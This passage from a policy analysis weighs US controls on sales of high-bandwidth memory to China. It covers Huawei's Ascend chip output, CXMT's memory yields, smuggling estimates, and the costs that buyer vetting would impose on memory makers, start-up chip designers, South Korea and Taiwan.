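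The quality of CXMT's memory is a second limit. One of The Standard's sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests. Huawei's 950DT needs about 1,000 GB/s from each of its four stacks. Standard HBM3 delivers 819 GB/s per stack and fast HBM3E about 1,229, so memory closer to HBM3 might be barely fast enough or might fall short. Huawei could make up some of the difference with a custom interface that has more data lines.

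Huawei has designed a memory stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian account of the advance programme for the ISSCC 2027 chip conference. The design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so one bad die can spoil a whole stack. If 90% of the dies on each wafer were good and the rest could not be repaired, only 59% of the stacks would contain no bad die. Huawei has not named the manufacturer.

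CXMT's new packaging plant in Shanghai should add capacity from the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware puts the plant's capacity at about 30,000 "units" a month but does not define a unit. If the units are stacks, a year's output would supply at most 90,000 950DTs. The units are more likely to be wafers, which would match the capacity Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have by then.

### Making chips with slower memory

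Huawei can also get around the shortage by using less HBM. Epoch thinks the cheaper memory in the 950PR is something like LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processors to be HBM. The 950PR also has only half the bandwidth of the 910C, though both have 128 GB of memory.

Huawei disagrees, calling the memory in the 950PR a proprietary form of HBM, and Tom's Hardware also counts it as HBM. If they are right, the 750,000 chips would need about 96 million GB of HBM, four times as much as Epoch thinks Huawei gets from Chinese makers for the 950DT. That much is unlikely with a 20–30% yield, so Epoch's explanation is more plausible. If Epoch is wrong, either China makes far more HBM than anyone has reported or smugglers bring in far more.

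The slower memory matters less when a language model reads a user's question, because the chip can process many words each time it fetches the model's parameters. Memory bandwidth limits the speed when the model writes its answer. With the 100 GB model from the earlier example, a 950PR would take about 63 milliseconds per word or word fragment, and a 950DT would take 25. Huawei markets the 950PR for reading questions and the 950DT for writing answers.

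The 950DT has the same processor as the 950PR but faster memory. It sells for more than 250,000 yuan, compared with just over 80,000 for the 950PR, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Some of the gap covers the cost of scarce HBM, but buyers would not pay three times as much if slower memory met their needs.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and considered LPDDR, a slower memory, unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch's estimate is 1.27 million, even without the chips that depend on smuggling. Only 520,000 of those have HBM and the rest use slower memory, so the forecast was too low for total output but closer for the more capable chips.

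Huawei seems likely to keep making chips with slower memory as well as chips with faster memory. Epoch saw no sign of slower memory in Huawei's plans after the 950PR, but a September 2026 roadmap includes a 960PR with a bandwidth of 2.4 TB/s, a quarter of the 960DT's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### After the stockpile runs out

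Smuggling will matter more after 2026, because the stockpile of foreign memory will soon run out. The 910Cs in Epoch's estimate, which use that memory, provide 39% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. If Huawei's other sources stayed the same in 2027, the 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory would account for 7.5% of its computing power, 13% of its memory bandwidth and a quarter of its chips with HBM.

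The other sources will change. Epoch expects Chinese HBM alone to support around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. If smuggling still supplied enough for 40,000, it would add only about 4%. A sales rule would therefore probably have its largest effect in 2027, after the stockpile runs out and before CXMT's expansion can replace it. That period will last longer if CXMT's yields stay poor.

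Smuggling could also grow. Epoch tested an extreme case in which Huawei gets ten times as much HBM from smuggling in 2028 as it does from Chinese makers. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, which is still only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per GB, more than the world's HBM supply was worth in 2025.

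### A small share or a scarce input

The extreme case can support opposite conclusions because an implausibly large amount of smuggled memory would increase Huawei's output elevenfold but still leave it far behind Nvidia.

People who care mainly about the overall American lead have good reason to think a sales rule would change little. The Council on Foreign Relations found that Huawei could not make up for its weaker chips even if it produced 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, well above Epoch AI's estimate. Smuggling of finished chips also looks like a bigger problem than smuggling of memory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. The Huawei chips that depend on memory smuggled in 2025 and 2026 equal about a quarter of the central estimate.

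The case for denying China HBM is that its factories can make more AI processors than it has HBM to equip. Patel and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited HBM, China's leading-edge factories could have supported over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If so, every four HBM stacks that China obtains allow it to make another 950DT, and no other part that Washington could withhold as easily would limit output as much. China asked for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks, which suggests that it also saw HBM as the constraint.

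This argument is weaker if processors are scarce too. Huawei said in September 2026 that it lacked the capacity to meet Chinese demand, and Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, has had difficulty expanding production. Epoch acknowledges that if processors or packaging ran short first, its figures for Chinese HBM would be upper limits. Blocking some memory would then reduce Huawei's chip output by less than the simple division implies.

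High black-market prices fit both views, because they show that Chinese chipmakers badly want the memory and that smugglers bring in too little to satisfy them. A 950DT has only four stacks, rather than the six to eight assumed earlier, so memory at the top reported price would cost about 43% of the card's price. Huawei could pay that and still have money left for the rest of the card, so the price alone will not keep the trade small.

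That possible growth is a better reason for a sales rule than the 80,000 chips Epoch estimates for 2026. If a front company obtained the 100,000 HBM3E stacks in the earlier example and workshops recovered them all, Huawei could make about 20,000 950DTs after packaging losses. Four such orders would be enough to make about 80,000.

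## What the rules would cost memory makers, smaller chip designers and allies

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of vetting HBM buyers. On plausible assumptions, the three memory makers would spend tens of millions of dollars a year, which is very little in a market worth $35 billion in 2025. New chip designers could lose more than that while waiting for memory. Companies in South Korea and Taiwan would do much of the checking, though their governments did not ask for it.

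### Staff, records and penalties for memory makers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates the extra paperwork whenever it changes its rules. It expected the December 2024 rule to add 75 licence applications a year, including those resulting from new red flags and new controls on chipmaking equipment. BIS allows 29.4 minutes for each application, or about 37 hours in total. It expected the foundry rule to add 375 applications, taking 184 hours, and 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours. At $150 an hour, all the foundry rule's paperwork would cost about $85,000 a year.

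These figures greatly understate the cost of vetting because they cover little more than filling in forms. They allow less than 14 minutes for each of the 1,704 submissions, which is not enough time to question a foundry, let alone visit a design office or test a chip.

A better estimate needs the number of unfamiliar buyers, the hours and wages that each check takes, and the cost of tests and visits. Suppose each memory maker checks the 200 unfamiliar firms in the earlier example and spends 200 hours on each at $150 an hour. It also spends $50,000 on tests and visits for each of 30 firms that want large quantities:

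annual cost per maker = (200 × 200 × $150) + (30 × $50,000) = $7.5 million

For all three makers, that comes to $22.5 million, or 0.06% of the 2025 market. Even ten times as much would be only 0.6%.

Checking buyers costs memory makers little because the cost depends on the number of buyers rather than the number of stacks. Four designers take over 90% of the supply, so most of it requires only four files, which staff can update from time to time. Checks cost much more relative to the price of a small order. The 200 hours for a full check cost $30,000, which is 0.7% of the price of 10,000 HBM3E stacks at $432 each but 35% of the price of 200 stacks. A memory maker that had to complete the full check before sending samples might turn a start-up away.

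Memory makers could avoid repeating each other's checks by accepting one audit of each buyer. An independent auditor would have to do it, because competitors could break competition law by exchanging customer lists and order sizes.

Counting stacks would probably be cheap too. At $432 each, $35 billion of HBM would be about 81 million stacks. If packaging houses could read each serial number twice at five cents a reading, this would cost about $8 million a year. The five-cent figure is only a guess, and the total leaves out software, secure storage and the witnessed destruction of scrap.

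Penalties are a larger financial risk than wages. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary settled with BIS for $252 million over chipmaking machines they had assembled in South Korea and sent to the Chinese foundry SMIC. The sum was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty On Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test*. A memory maker that risks a fine that large may refuse an honest buyer whose documents are incomplete, especially if another customer wants the same stacks.

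### Lost sales, now and after the shortage

At the end of 2026, a memory maker that turns away one customer can almost always sell to another. Demand from AI data centres exceeds the supply of memory, and DRAM and flash prices rose more than sevenfold in the year to February, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Wire China. By early August, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had allocated all the DRAM and HBM they would make in 2027, according to 鲍, in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*. Buyers typically got 60–70% of what they wanted. The original report, Han (2026), *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, is slightly more cautious, describing much of the negotiation as complete.

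The revenue a maker loses by refusing a buyer depends on whether it can resell the memory:

lost revenue = value of refused orders × share the maker cannot resell

If memory makers wrongly refused a tenth of the $3.2 billion of HBM that went to buyers outside the big four in 2025, they would turn away $320 million of orders. In a shortage, they would lose almost nothing because they could resell the memory to other buyers. If half went unsold, they would lose $160 million in sales, or about 0.5% of the HBM market. They could limit later losses by using more of their wafers for ordinary DRAM, as long as ordinary DRAM stayed scarce.

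Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive said supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. SK hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030 and has long-term agreements for more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign early, so these forecasts deserve some caution. A slump in AI spending could end the shortage much sooner.

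A glut of HBM would again tempt memory makers to sell to Chinese customers, as Samsung did in 2024 when it had HBM to spare. Long-term contracts may reduce that temptation. Samsung has reportedly signed such contracts with ten major customers and included minimum prices (Krishna, *Samsung's Memory Chip Production Capacity Is Reportedly Booked Until 2029*).

But if the contracts oblige customers to take the memory, the surplus will build up at chip designers instead, and a duty on memory makers would not cover its resale. A promise to offer leftover stacks back to the maker would not help much, because the maker would not want them in a glut. A government that adopts a rule during the shortage should therefore cover resale from the start, even though surplus stacks are rare today.

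### Delay for new chip designers

A short delay in approval can set a new designer back a year. According to 鲍, the makers' allocations for 2027 included smaller buyers that had already received memory in 2026. Some companies did not know that July and August were the crucial months, because those that knew kept quiet to protect their own share. A start-up that won approval in September could have found no memory left to buy for 2027.

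The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is poorly placed to decide quickly. It processed licence applications more slowly on average amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*. It also postponed the foundry rule's deadline for small designers with less than a week to go. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explains that applicants needed more time to apply and BIS needed more time to process the applications. Designers apply by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more of these requests but only 20 more approved designers, and it did not explain the difference.

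The administration has proposed raising BIS's budget by $215 million, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). More staff would shorten the queue, but BIS would have to hire and train them first.

No public estimate covers the cost of such delays. BIS did not analyse how the HBM rule or the foundry rule would affect small businesses, because the law exempted both rules from that requirement. An estimate would need the number of new designers that use HBM, their monthly spending and how much longer than usual they would wait. If 20 start-ups each spent $2 million a month and waited six months longer than usual, they would spend $240 million in that time without a chip to sell, over ten times the memory makers' $22.5 million. The loss would be smaller, since engineers can write software or start on the next design in the meantime, but a start-up with one product and a year of cash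 might not survive.

The shortage would delay many of these firms anyway. A vetting rule does additional harm only to designers that could otherwise have bought memory.

### Confidential designs and established rivals

A designer would have to reveal its processor's speed, launch date and customers' names to prove that the chip is real. Samsung designs processors as well as making memory, so a start-up buying from it could be giving its plans to a competitor. A large designer can negotiate strict limits on who sees this information, but a start-up that urgently needs 500 stacks has little bargaining power. An independent auditor could examine the plans and tell the memory maker only whether the buyer had passed and how many stacks it could justify.

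An approved-buyer list could also favour established companies. When officials chose the first companies for the foundry rule's lists, they considered, among other factors, "a longstanding history of advanced IC purchases" and the volume of the company's trade in chips, neither of which a new firm has. BIS allows firms with only credible plans to apply, but under the January 2025 rule the committee will apply the same factors to later decisions. Any memory that a start-up could not buy would probably go to one of the four large designers.

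A supplier can also cut off a customer without a government decision. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, on its "no sell" list in June 2025, while the Commerce Department was investigating the company for possible export violations. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the American government's account of the case does not explain Nvidia's reasons or announce charges against Megaspeed. Nvidia may have had good grounds, but an honest chip designer refused in the same way by all three memory makers would have no other source of advanced HBM. BIS could require sellers to give a written reason and let the designer appeal to officials, who could withhold details that might help a smuggler.

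### Provisional approval and small orders

Neither of the two size thresholds proposed in the industry's comments on the foundry rule would transfer directly to memory. In one, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and offered to exclude chips with HBM from the exemption if BIS was concerned about them. Applied to memory sales, a transistor threshold would exempt the kind of weak processor that smugglers reportedly use.

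The association also suggested a limit of 600 unpackaged dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared prototype run. With two to four stacks per chip, 600 dies would need 1,200 to 2,400 stacks. At the reported Chinese price of $4,000 a stack, they would be worth $4.8 million to $9.6 million, and a smuggler could join several runs. A safer exemption would cover perhaps 200 stacks a year per buyer, counting purchases from all three memory makers by all companies under the same owner.

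Provisional approval, which the foundry rule offers applicants for 180 days, could help designers that need more than samples. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the postponement spared designers in allied countries from worrying about those 180 days running out. For memory, BIS could keep provisional approval in force until it decided on the application, but limit the quantity sold. A seller might release 200 stacks at a time and send the next batch only after the packaging house had accounted for the last. A front company could still divert the first batch, but an honest designer would not lose its supply while waiting for a decision.

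### The burden on South Korea and Taiwan

Samsung and SK hynix would have to do most of the vetting, since they make most of the world's HBM. When the HBM controls came out in December 2024, a legal analysis published by Mondaq predicted that South Korean memory makers might be affected most, through supply-chain reviews and more checks on end users. Samsung is especially exposed because it also makes and packages processors for other companies. After the November 2026 rule, Samsung, like TSMC, halted some shipments to Chinese customers while it waited for American licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

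Seoul also has reason to doubt that Washington would keep a new rule narrow. In December 2024, South Korea's trade ministry assured companies that their standing permission to receive controlled goods would protect their plants in China, KBS World reported. BIS withdrew that permission a year later. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* reports that BIS expected the change, which also covered an Intel subsidiary, to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. That is over 13 times the BIS estimate for the whole December 2024 rule.

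In Taiwan, the cost would fall mainly on distributors, packaging houses and firms that design chips for others. The design firms would have the most difficulty, because they buy memory for clients that may want to keep a new product secret. In the Megaspeed case, investigators asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales. As a result, The Legal 500 expects suppliers to demand more documents from distributors, and faster. Nobody has estimated this cost for HBM. An estimate would need the share of HBM that passes through intermediaries and the profit they make on it, neither of which is public.

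Both governments could object that Washington would be regulating a sale from a South Korean company to a Taiwanese one. They could also complain that the rules are inconsistent with US policy on chip sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences for about 879,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, including Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, which both contain HBM. It is unclear how many of those chips were shipped. Even if South Korean officials accepted that finished chips are easier to limit than loose memory, they might wonder why their companies should turn away small customers while American companies can get licences to sell to large Chinese ones.

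Washington could reduce the friction by exempting countries that adopt equivalent rules. In December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some of its requirements for chipmaking equipment, as Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains. South Korea had no equivalent controls and got no exemption. If Washington offered a similar exemption for HBM and South Korea adopted equivalent rules, Seoul could vet buyers under its own law and hear their appeals. But South Korea would then be more exposed to Chinese retaliation, because Samsung and SK hynix have large plants in China.

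### Whether tighter controls speed up China's memory industry

Critics argue that export controls help China's own suppliers, because Chinese buyers who lose access to foreign goods have to use domestic ones, which gives the suppliers revenue and practice. Rhodium Group concluded in 2024 that American controls had so far accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. It pointed out that the combined sales of China's five largest listed makers of chipmaking equipment had grown at an annualised 30% or more in each of nine consecutive quarters. Charles Wessner of CSIS adds that lost sales reduce American companies' research budgets.

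The usual reply is that China was already trying as hard as it could. In the December 2024 rule, BIS wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California draws nearly the opposite lesson from the growth of Chinese memory makers, telling The Wire China that they had become stronger because loopholes let foreign suppliers keep selling them chipmaking equipment. Both explanations could be partly right, since a protected market and imported tools would each help a new manufacturer.

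The important question for a rule on HBM buyers is how much extra demand it would create for CXMT. The rule would remove only smuggled memory, since direct sales to China are already restricted. Based on Epoch AI's speculative figures for 2026, that is about 12 million GB, or some 333,000 stacks of 36 GB. If Chinese buyers paid CXMT the full $4,000 for each replacement stack, it would gain $1.3 billion. CXMT had sales of $7.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so this would add about 4% to a year's revenue at that rate.

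Even that overstates the effect, because low yields, not a lack of customers, limit CXMT's HBM output. Chinese chipmakers already have a strong reason to help CXMT improve, since they pay several times the normal price for smuggled memory. The rule might still make them somewhat more willing to test early products and report faults. Estimating that effect would require data on how fast CXMT's yields rise with more orders, and none are public.

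Wrongly refusing honest buyers could help CXMT more in the long run. Only 3% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China and Hong Kong, but the shortage has led foreign companies, reportedly including Apple and Dell, to consider buying its ordinary memory. CXMT has little HBM to spare for foreign customers today. Once its production improves, a start-up in Taiwan or Singapore that all three established makers had refused might become one of its first foreign HBM customers.
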